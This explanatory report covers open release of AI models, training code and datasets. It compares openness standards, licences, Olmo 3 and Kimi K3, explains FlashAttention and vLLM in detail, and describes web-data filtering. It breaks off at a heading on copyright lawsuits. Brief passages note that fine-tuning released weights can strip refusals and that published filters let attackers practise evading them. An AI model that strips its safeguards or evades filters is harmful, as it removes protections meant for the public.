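# Open release of AI models, code and datasets: use by leading AI companies and effects on safety

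## What can be released and what each part lets others do

Open release in artificial intelligence means publishing a model, the software that trained it or the data it learned from, so that anyone can download them. Universities, non-profit institutes and companies all do this, but they differ widely in how much they publish. Companies that sell access to their own models also build on what others have released. Open release affects safety because outsiders can study a capable model and find its faults, but they can also alter it and use it for harm, and its maker cannot recall it once it is public. What outsiders can do depends on which parts the maker has published.

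### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It writes answers, computer code or commands to other software by repeating this step.

Making a model starts with training data. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing in its first stage alone. Anyone who has such data can search it for private details, copyrighted books, or the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains why being able to check for benchmark questions matters. Much research on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial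 and reward, used models whose earlier training data was secret. If that data included test questions, a model could improve even when the rewards were unrelated to correct answers, and an outsider could not tell this from real learning.

Training code is the software that cleans the data, spreads the computation over hundreds or thousands of chips and adjusts the model. Other developers can reuse it to train their own models. They can also check how the original developer trained its model, but they cannot repeat the training without the data.

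Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. These numbers determine how the model turns an input into an output, according to a report on open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its inner workings directly, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. The final weights don't show how the model changed during training, but checkpoints, the copies that developers save along the way, do. Olmicro, a set of five small models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 30 November 2026, comes with checkpoints from the whole of training, so a researcher can see when an ability appears, or go back to an earlier point and try a different training recipe from there.

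Post-training turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained separate specialists for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each specialist acted in a test environment, a checker scored the outcome, and training reinforced the behavior that scored well. The team then merged the specialists into one model and used a final round of training on worked examples to fill the remaining gaps. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. All these effects are stored in the weights. Publishing the post-training data and code as well lets others apply the same training to a different model.

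A commercial service also includes a serving system, made up of the machines that run the weights and the filters that inspect requests and answers. These filters can affect test results. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports a coding test of 80 tasks, some about cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "fell back" on 13 of them, apparently to a less capable model, and 10 triggered the cyber guard of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such filters are part of the service, so a person who downloads a model's weights does not get them. If a developer published its filters too, outsiders could audit them, but attackers could also practice evading them.

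Rebuilding a model from scratch takes data, code, the post-training recipe and a lot of money. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that building their 32-billion-parameter model (a parameter is a single weight) took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure mostly covers running the finished recipe and leaves out the research that might go into a new one. Few outsiders will spend that much to check someone else's work. They more often benefit from a complete release by taking the part they need.

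### Open-weight, fully open, open source

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and training code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement uses "fully open" in much this sense, and applies the term to Stanford's Marin and the Swiss project Apertus as well. These categories describe releases, and a product can move from one to another. NTIA points out that a company may take an open base model, customise it and sell the result as a closed service.

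The term "open source" is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has extended the idea to AI in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To allow this, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself need not be public, but the developer must list what is publicly available or for sale, say where to get it, and describe whatever cannot be shared. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, an explanatory text from the Open Source Initiative, states a slightly stronger requirement, that developers share all the data they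 legally can.

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, take a different route. Their framework, which the Linux Foundation's lead author and co-authors from universities and IBM drew up, sorts releases into classes according to which of 17 components they contain:

| Class | What the developer must publish under open licences |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and summary documents on the model and its data |
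| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints |

The two standards part company over data. Take a medical model whose developer trained it on hospital records. With a full enough description of the records it could satisfy the Open Source Initiative, yet it could never reach Class I. The Initiative's rule leaves room for data that nobody may lawfully publish, and the price is that outsiders have to trust the description. In the other direction, a Class III model may come without any training code and would fail the Initiative's test, though White and colleagues would call it open. (The datasets are the one exception to their licensing rule: they may carry any licence or none.)

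Neither standard allows limits on use. White and colleagues class GPT-J, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, as open because it is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. They exclude BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

### What licences control

The developer of a closed model controls its use by controlling the machines it runs on, whereas a developer that publishes weights has only the licence, which states what a lawful user may do and has uncertain legal standing. White and colleagues argue that the usual licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, suit software but not weights, because weights are data and most such licences don't mention data. They see a risk that a developer could demand royalties after its model had spread, and they call the matter an untested grey area. The Open Source Initiative leaves open whether weights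 need a licence at all or are "free by their nature". White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. They also note that people republish fine-tuned versions of restricted models under permissive terms, which the original licences do not allow. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but NTIA judges them hard to enforce.

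Commercial terms are easier to enforce, because the companies they bind can be found and have money to pay damages. One example is the licence for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. It lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell copies of the model free of charge, with two conditions. A business that sells access to the model, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the licence for the earlier K2 contained only the display requirement. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over the revenue threshold.

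The licence requires users to obey the law but does not list forbidden uses. It also exempts internal use, as long as the company does not share the model, its outputs or its abilities with third parties. A rival laboratory can therefore run K3 in its own research without telling anyone, which is one reason the public record of what companies use is incomplete.

### Olmo 3 and Kimi K3 side by side

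Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is about as complete as any release of a model its size. Moonshot's release statement for K3, which Wallstreetcn carried in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), lists the weights, a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure.

| Part | Olmo 3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 7 and 32 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Intermediate checkpoints | From every stage | None listed |
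| Pre-training data | The mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it | Method of collection only |
| Training code | Pre-training, post-training and data preparation | Selected tools: a communication library, an attention component, a sandbox for agents |
| Post-training | Datasets and code | Description in the technical report |
| Testing | Test code and results | Results, including in-house tests |
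| Training logs | Yes | None listed |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 License |

The Olmo column follows the inventory that Ettinger and colleagues give, with the licence taken from VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3's datasets stayed private. The K3 release includes more software than the word "open-weight" suggests. Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, counted six code repositories under MIT or Apache 2.0, although two of them are demonstrations that the model wrote.

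Olmo 3 has the main components that Class I requires. K3 falls outside both schemes because some businesses must ask permission before using it. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently saying "open weight" rather than "open source". Researchers can fine-tune either model and study its internals, but only Olmo 3 lets them trace an odd answer back to the documents that may have caused it.

K3, however, is far more capable. Moonshot reports that K3 scores 93.5% on the Diamond subset of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.1%. Ettinger and colleagues report 57.5% on GPQA for their best model. The test versions may differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. Newer fully open models have come closer. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of work with software tools, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* scores 65.3, compared with K3's reported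 76.5, and its makers have published 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data across the six models. For now, someone who wants to study how a model was made will usually choose a different model from someone who wants the strongest one to download.

### What sets open weights apart

The weights matter most for safety because they are enough to let a stranger use the model's abilities. White and colleagues list five distinctive properties of released weights: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and no way to monitor or moderate what people do with it. Each has benefits and drawbacks.

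Besides fine-tuning a model, users can store its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, cut parts out, or merge it with other models. NTIA notes that these last three methods need no new data. Adapting a model takes far less skill and computing power than training one, whether the aim is to add a neglected language or to stop the model refusing requests.

When a model runs locally, no prompt has to leave the building, which hospitals and banks may need. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that Nextcloud, a collaboration platform used by Germany's federal government, chose Olmo 3 for AI on its customers' own machines. Local use also keeps a model fixed. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, notes that researchers can rerun open weights indefinitely, while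 commercial services may change a model without changing its name.

The same privacy prevents the developer from seeing how people use the model. A company running a closed service can watch for suspicious requests and cut off accounts, but a developer can't do either when others run the published weights themselves. The developer also can't take the model back. Hugging Face could delete the files, but people who already had them could keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut down.

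This last point is somewhat weaker for large models. Ai2 says Olmo 3 can run on a laptop, but K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and the biggest models mostly run in commercial data centres. NTIA reasons that legal means such as takedown requests are more effective there, because the data centre's operator is a company subject to court orders.

### Who counts as an academic group

An academic group is a university laboratory or a non-profit research body, working alone or leading a collaboration. Ai2, EleutherAI and the university team behind K2-Horizon qualify. Moonshot publishes research but does not qualify, because it is neither kind of organization.

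Few large projects involve only companies or only universities and nonprofits. Olmo 3 lists only authors from Ai2 and eight universities or institutes, but Ai2 has ties to companies. Ai2 (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia jointly awarded $152 million to an open-model project that it leads, and that Google Cloud offers Ai2's models to customers. Three of the K2-Horizon models also copy their depth, width and attention layout from the Qwen3 models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Classifying projects by who leads them settles most cases but is sometimes unfair, because it credits a university with work that a company paid for and would credit a company with a method that a doctoral student worked out there over a summer.

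## Academic software in the training and serving of large models

Some of the software that companies use to train and run large models began in university laboratories. A group at Stanford wrote the first version of FlashAttention, which speeds up the central calculation of a language model. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote vLLM, which lets one machine answer many users at once. Both are free to download. They leave a model's answers essentially unchanged but make them cheaper to produce, so developers can afford to train on longer texts and can serve more customers with each chip.

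### Why attention waits for memory

Most large language models are transformers, a design in which every token draws on the tokens before it through a calculation known as attention. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of other tokens to get a score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For a text of N tokens, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the steps are (leaving out a constant that scales the scores):

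S = QKᵀ, then P = softmax(S), then O = PV

Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row. S and P have N² entries each, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation.

Researchers had long tried to cut this work by approximation, for instance by skipping some pairs of tokens. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many of these methods reduced the arithmetic but did not make programs faster, because the processors were mostly waiting for data. Nvidia's A100 chip has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 TB a second. It also has 192 KB of fast memory beside each of its 108 processors, which delivers an estimated 19 TB or so a second. The standard attention program computes the whole table S and writes it to main memory. It then reads S back to apply the softmax,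 writes P, and reads P back to multiply it by the values. For a layer with 16 parallel sets of queries and keys, processing 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, S alone fills about 2.1 GB at two bytes per number.

FlashAttention never stores the full table of attention scores. It uses tiling, which splits the keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast memory. It loads one block and compares the queries with it, one block of queries at a time. The scores stay in fast memory, and the program writes out only the running result. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total over the entire row, and the program has only part of the row at a time.

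The solution is to keep two extra numbers per row, the largest score so far and the sum so far. Programs normally subtract the row's largest score before they take exponentials, so that the numbers don't grow too large for the computer; this leaves the weights unchanged, since it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally. When a new block raises the maximum from m to m′, the program multiplies the old sum by e^(m − m′) and then adds the new terms. Take a row with the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, split into two blocks:

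| Scores seen | Running maximum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 3 | e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) = 1.135 |
| 1, 3, 2, 5 | 5 | 1.135 × e^(3−5) + e^(2−5) + e^(5−5) = 1.203 |

Computing all four at once gives e^(−4) + e^(−2) + e^(−3) + 1, which is also 1.203. The program treats the weighted values the same way. If the four tokens have the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the first block contributes 21.35. The program scales that down to 2.89 when the maximum rises, adds 41.49 from the second block, and divides the total by 1.203 to get 36.9. The standard method gives the same answer, because FlashAttention makes no approximations apart from rounding.

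Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights should change and uses P again. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the two numbers per row, and recomputes the scores block by block. In a test on an A100, Dao and colleagues found that it needed more operations than the standard program, 75.2 billion against 66.6 billion, but reduced traffic to main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

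How much traffic the method saves depends on the hardware and the model. The standard program moves on the order of N² numbers, while FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where d is the length of a query and M is how many numbers fit in fast memory. If fast memory holds 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about one twelfth when d = 64 and about one third when d = 128. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this order of growth for every size of fast memory.

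Attention is only one part of training, so the speedup for a whole model varies. BERT-large, a text-analysis model, trained 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry speed contest. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as it did with two widely used libraries. The MLPerf record is the harder comparison because contestants tune their programs for speed.

### Newer chips and newer versions

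Each generation of chips has needed a new version of FlashAttention. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the A100's processors and roughly doubled the speed, reaching 50 to 73% of the chip's theoretical maximum, up from 25 to 40% with the first version. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) reports a further speedup of 1.5 to 2 times from using features of the next generation of chips, which includes the H100.

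Main memory is no longer the biggest obstacle on Nvidia's B200. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) note in *FlashAttention-4* that each of the chip's processors multiplies matrices twice as fast as on the H100 but computes exponentials no faster. Each can perform 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each 128 numbers long, the multiplication and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. At the H100's rates, the multiplication would take 2,048 cycles, long enough to compute the exponentials in parallel without adding time.

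Their program therefore computes some exponentials with a polynomial, on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. It also skips the rescaling step when the running maximum rises by less than a set threshold. In the example above, a threshold higher than 2 would leave 3 as the reference point. The sum would then be 8.89, but the weighted values would grow by the same factor as the sum, so the final division would still give 36.9.

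Zadouri and colleagues measured FlashAttention-4 at up to 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71% of the B200's maximum. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a program in Triton, a language for writing chip routines. According to the project's web announcement, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, its developers worked with the cuDNN team to build some of the techniques into Nvidia's library, and the library's latest version is now about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

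Company engineers have since improved FlashAttention. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), from Meta and Colfax Research, describes a rebuilt pipeline that improved performance by 7.3% on average over 24 test cases. Forward-pass performance rose 13% when every token could attend to every other, but fell 1.5% when each token could attend only to those before it, as in language models.

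FlashAttention has always drawn partly on industry work. The ICML workshop talk abstract *Open-Source Attention Optimizations* traces it back to a fused attention routine in Apex, an Nvidia library. The fourth version has six authors, who all list a company affiliation, and three also list a university.

### vLLM and the key-value cache

A model generates each new token of an answer using the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The server saves these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. It also handles many requests together, so that the chip can read the model's weights once per step for the whole group. Larger groups lower the cost of each request, but the memory used by the cache limits how many requests fit.

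Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the sums for a model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and a width of 5,120. In 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, one token needs

2 (a key and a value) × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes,

or about 0.82 MB. A text of 2,048 tokens, the longest this model can handle, takes about 1.7 GB. On an A100 with 40 GB, the weights occupy 26 GB and leave about 12 GB for the cache, room for some 15,700 tokens.

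Earlier serving systems stored each request's cache in one continuous block of memory. Since the length of an answer isn't known in advance, they reserved enough space for the longest possible one. A request that ended after 300 tokens left 1,748 of its 2,048 places empty, or about 85%. With this much space reserved for each request, only seven fit on the chip. Kwon and colleagues measured such systems and found that between 20.4% and 38.2% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

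Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago with paging. They divide memory into small pages of equal size, assign them as a program needs them, and keep a table of where each one is. vLLM manages the cache the same way, in blocks that hold 16 tokens each, and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. The 300-token request takes 19 blocks, or 304 places, and wastes four. If every request were that long, 51 would fit in the memory that held seven before.

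On recorded chatbot conversations, vLLM processed 4.3 times as many requests at once as a system that reserved memory for the maximum length, and 2.2 times as many as an ideal version that knew every answer's length beforehand. Kwon and colleagues report that vLLM served two to four times as many requests overall at the same delay. Its main rival, Orca, was not public, so they tested their own copies, which might have performed worse than the original. The gain was small for a 175-billion-parameter model running short texts on large-memory chips, where arithmetic limited the speed. vLLM's attention routine also ran 20 to 26% slower than Nvidia's because it had to look up scattered blocks of memory.

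Paging also lets requests share memory. If a translation service puts the same instructions and examples before every sentence, vLLM can store their keys and values once and point each request's table to them. It copies a shared block only when a request is about to write to it. vLLM handled 3.58 times as much traffic as the ideal version of Orca when the shared opening was 341 tokens long, and 1.67 times as much when it was 80 tokens long.

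Newer models use less cache per token. Tencent's Hy3 has 64 sets of queries but only 8 of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each set of queries had its own keys and values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that this also reduces the data FlashAttention has to move. But Hy3 accepts texts of 256,000 tokens, over a hundred times as long as those in the 2023 experiments, so memory can still run short.

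Much of vLLM's recent speed comes from other work. In a May 2026 post about speed rankings, the vLLM team describes merging small operations in the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, aiming to cut them from about 33 per layer to about ten. This made single requests 1.28 times as fast. The cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM to serve another Chinese model, Qwen 3.5 397B, and came first for output speed among 12 providers compared by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The ranking also reflects chips and tuning, so it can't isolate vLLM's contribution, but it shows that a leading commercial service can run on freely available software. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can benefit from the same improvements, though whether that adds to the risk of releasing the weights is a separate question.

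### SGLang, FlashInfer and Ray

SGLang is a serving system, like vLLM, started by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and two other universities. They designed it for programs that call a model many times, such as agents. It keeps the caches of earlier requests in a tree arranged by their opening tokens. When a new request starts with the same tokens, as each further turn of a conversation does, the server reuses the matching part. SGLang also speeds up answers that must follow a fixed format. *SGLang* (2023) reports up to 6.4 times the throughput of other systems, but several of the test tasks, such as conversations and tests with worked examples, repeat long openings, which suits the method.

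FlashInfer works one level lower, as a library of attention and other routines that serving systems call. It stores differently arranged caches in one common format, builds routines to fit the model in use, and spreads the work of long and short requests evenly across the chip. Nvidia says it began at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and OctoAI, a start-up that Nvidia later bought. Nvidia now releases its fastest routines for running language models through FlashInfer, including some from its own serving system, TensorRT-LLM.

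Ray, another Berkeley project, spreads a Python program over many machines, starts the tasks and passes data between them, but does none of the model's arithmetic. The acknowledgements in *Ray* (2017) list a grant from the US National Science Foundation and gifts from companies including Alibaba, Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. vLLM originally needed Ray to place different layers of a model on different machines. Engineers at Meta later wrote a version that works without Ray, because some users manage their machines in other ways.

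### How good the evidence of use is

The best evidence that a company uses a library is the company's own statement of what it runs and where, but such statements are often vague. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used software for building neural networks, published a post that its team at Meta wrote with vLLM's developers. Meta had begun to move "some of our development effort" onto vLLM, and its engineers had built a prototype on it for serving models at large scale. The post also describes plans to use vLLM to produce the trial answers that reinforcement learning needs, but it does not name a Meta product that runs on vLLM. *FlashInfer* (2025) is even less specific, mentioning deployment "at scale in production-level systems" without identifying any of them.

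Code contributions are harder to fake, because they take engineers' time and leave a public trail. The clearest case is Tencent, which in 2026 added two sets of routines to vLLM that it had developed for its own large-scale service. According to the vLLM post announcing them, the routines cut the wait for Hy3's first token by about 24% and the time for each later token by about 17%, compared with vLLM's defaults. Tencent's own service may not run on vLLM, though. The attention routine supports only Hy3 models for now, and Tencent gains if outsiders can run Hy3 fast. Chip makers have a similar motive to see popular software run well on their products. Contributions therefore prove that a company has a commercial interest in a library, but only suggest that it uses the library internally.

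FlashAttention has spread mostly by becoming part of other software. Together AI, a cloud company where several of FlashAttention's inventors hold positions, reports that PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries include it and that Meta and Mistral have contributed code. The acknowledgements in *FlashAttention-3* confirm the PyTorch integration and name the engineer responsible. A programmer who calls PyTorch's built-in attention function may run FlashAttention without having chosen it, and a company that uses only Nvidia's cuDNN may still benefit from FlashAttention's ideas. This kind of evidence shows that a method is available to nearly everyone, but not who relies on it for a particular model.

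Download counts are easy to find but hard to interpret. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* reports that in mid-2026 vLLM had more than 86,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, 5.6 million monthly installations through Python's package system, and 2.5 million monthly downloads of ready-made software images. Its author, Luu, works at Inferact, a company that vLLM's developers founded. A star is only a bookmark. An automated test that reinstalls vLLM every night adds thirty downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to ten thousand machines adds one.

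A better measure is whether other programs use the library. Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries Shaping Open Source Projects and Communities*, distinguish three levels of evidence: a project refers to a library, its code calls the library's functions, or its history records when developers added the library and whether they maintained it. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, searched GitHub for Python files that import one of five serving libraries. They then removed projects that were unpopular, had been inactive for a year, had only one contributor or had fewer than 100 commits.

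| Library | GitHub stars, November 2025 | Projects that import it | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 56,300 | 7,057 | 1,821 |
| SGLang | 17,200 | 315 | 54 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 13,200 | 70 | 15 |
| LMDeploy | 6,900 | 463 | 45 |
| FlashInfer | 3,600 | 371 | 52 |

A library's stars are a poor guide to its use. FlashInfer has the fewest stars of the five but nearly as many serious users as SGLang. TensorRT-LLM has many stars but hardly any serious users. vLLM has a large lead on both measures, though the method probably exaggerates it. Operators can start a serving system from the command line, which leaves no import line in a Python file, so the count may miss much of SGLang's use. FlashInfer's count is too low because vLLM itself uses it. Luu recalls that a new FlashInfer release once broke vLLM's tests because the build had picked it up automatically. Majidi and colleagues found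 that 23 of the 52 FlashInfer projects also used another of the five libraries, compared with 28 of vLLM's 1,821.

Wide use also means that a fault can affect many users. According to Luu, version 0.20.0 of vLLM, released in May 2026, failed when splitting OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss across several new Nvidia chips, and sharply slowed another model. The project had no end-to-end test of these models on that hardware, and it had to issue two emergency patches within days. It now tests 17 combinations of model and chip every night. Companies lend it much of the hardware, and Luu thanks staff from Amazon, AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, for help with testing.

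### The private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

All these counts come from public code, but the largest AI services run on private code. None of the three companies has published a list of the software that serves its closed models. FlashAttention and vLLM have permissive licences, so a company can use them internally without disclosing it, as it can with Kimi K3.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said at a Ray conference in 2022 that the company was using Ray to train its largest models. This is direct evidence about a frontier developer, but it is four years old and doesn't show how much OpenAI's current training system still depends on Ray. Luu's list of people who helped with testing includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which proves little, since a company can use vLLM without helping to test it. vLLM's nightly tests include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's open-weight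 Gemma 4, which is evidence that outsiders run those models on vLLM, but not evidence of how OpenAI serves ChatGPT or Google serves Gemini.

The vLLM team writes that the fastest serving software was historically proprietary, built inside cloud companies, AI labs and chip makers, but argues that this is no longer true. However, the rankings it cites compare services that run open-weight models. Outsiders can't run a closed model on vLLM to see whether it would beat the developer's own system, so the claim remains untested for closed models, the case that matters most to these three companies.

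Google is the least likely of the three to run the original code on all its systems, because it does much of its AI work on its own chips, TPUs, and FlashAttention's routines are written for Nvidia chips. Engineers can, however, rewrite the running softmax and the paged cache for any chip. Google's staff have worked on vLLM, which supports TPUs, so the company knows the software well. It is not publicly known whether Gemini's servers use the same methods or better ones that Google has kept secret.

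## Public datasets and what is known of their use by AI companies

It is harder to find out what data a company trained on than what software it runs. A developer needs to download a dataset only once, and nobody can recover a list of sources from a model's weights. Most of the evidence comes from papers that companies published before about 2023 and from authors who later sued them.

Large text datasets usually start with web pages copied by Common Crawl, a non-profit organization that lets anyone download its copies. Most of this material is unsuitable for training, so developers have to select from it. Ai2 published Dolma 3, the data used to train Olmo 3, with a count of what each selection step removed. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such steps matter by training models that differed only in their data.

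### From web pages to training data

For the web portion of Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues counted documents at each step and tokens at the end.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion (8.14 trillion tokens) |
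| Selection for the training mix | 3.15 billion (4.51 trillion tokens) |

Web pages contain menus, adverts and formatting code, so a program must first extract the main text. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but Li and colleagues found that other programs extracted it better. They scored models on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 20.7 when trained on Common Crawl's text and 24.1 when trained on text extracted by Resiliparse, a free program that Ai2 also used.

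Ai2's rules then removed known spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that wasn't in English. Filtering for other languages removes far more. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model for mobile devices, whose developers started with a single snapshot of 2.3 billion documents. Their language filter kept 0.83% of them, and after the other filters and the removal of duplicates, 1.9 million remained, or 0.08% of the original.

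Common Crawl contains many duplicates because it visits the same sites repeatedly and because sites copy each other. Ai2 removed them in three passes. The first compared fingerprints of each document's text and discarded 67% of the pool as exact copies. The second looked for near-duplicates, such as an article that appears on two sites under different headers, and kept the most recent version. The third searched for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and removed 14% of the remaining text, leaving at least one copy of each passage.

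Li and colleagues identify quality filtering by a trained model as the key step. The best filter they tried was also one of the simplest, a program called fastText that scores a document by its words and word pairs. It raised the small model's score from 27.5 to 30.2, while ranking pages by the links that point to them, an idea from web search, lowered it to 26.1. The results also depended heavily on the examples of good text used to train the filter. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when those examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Human ratings of quality were little help in picking good data.

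The last step is mixing, which sets how much of each kind of text goes into the training data. Li and colleagues tried a recipe with one third of the text from Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. It improved the scores of models trained on weaker web datasets by up to 2.2 points, but lowered the score for their own filtered dataset by 1.2 points. Ai2 instead tuned its proportions by training many tiny models on different mixes, using the results to predict how any mix would perform, and picking the best. It also discarded the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. When Ai2 tested the tuned mix of web topics on a 1-billion-parameter model, performance fell on only 13 of 54 tasks, and only slightly. Extra sources can therefore help or hurt, depending on the proportions and on how good the web text already is. In the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, web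 pages make up 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%.

Li and colleagues filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens down to 3.8 trillion, added code and mathematics, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. So by 2024, a small model trained on public data could come close in general knowledge to one trained on a company's private data, though it was weaker in code and mathematics. The team didn't have the resources to test larger models, or to repeat its experiments often enough to measure how much scores vary by chance.

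Others have since reused these datasets, although even a well-documented one leaves some choices open. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained its models on Dolma 3. Its count of 6.35 trillion tokens differs from Ai2's because its software splits words differently. It also kept the repeated passages that Ai2 had marked for removal, since the dataset didn't specify how to remove them. These passages appeared in 14.3% of documents but made up only 1.63% of the text.

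### Sources that companies named themselves

AI companies once described their training data fairly openly. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed a filtered version of Common Crawl, pages that Reddit users had linked to, Wikipedia, and two book collections identified only as Books1 and Books2. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model named every source and gave its share of the data.

EleutherAI published The Pile at the end of 2020 as a ready-made mix of about 300 billion tokens from 22 sources, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Microsoft and Nvidia listed parts of The Pile as training data in their 2022 paper on a joint model, Megatron-Turing NLG, and Meta did the same that year in its paper on OPT.

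For images, the best-known public dataset is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It consists of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, which LAION extracted from Common Crawl. Stability AI and its academic partners trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Google's 2022 paper on its image generator Imagen lists an earlier, smaller set, LAION-400M, among the training data.

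These disclosures had mostly ended by 2023. OpenAI did not describe the dataset in its GPT-4 report that year, citing competition and safety. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the developers of open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma described their data only in broad terms, if at all. In published research, however, the use of open datasets grew. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, and found that the share of experimental papers using open datasets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. Many of those datasets are small collections for testing, so the figure doesn't show how developers trained their largest models.

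Company staff have also helped build public datasets. Li and Fang each listed affiliations with both Apple and the University of Washington. This shows that Apple employees knew the data well, but not that Apple trained a product on it.

### What copyright lawsuits have shown

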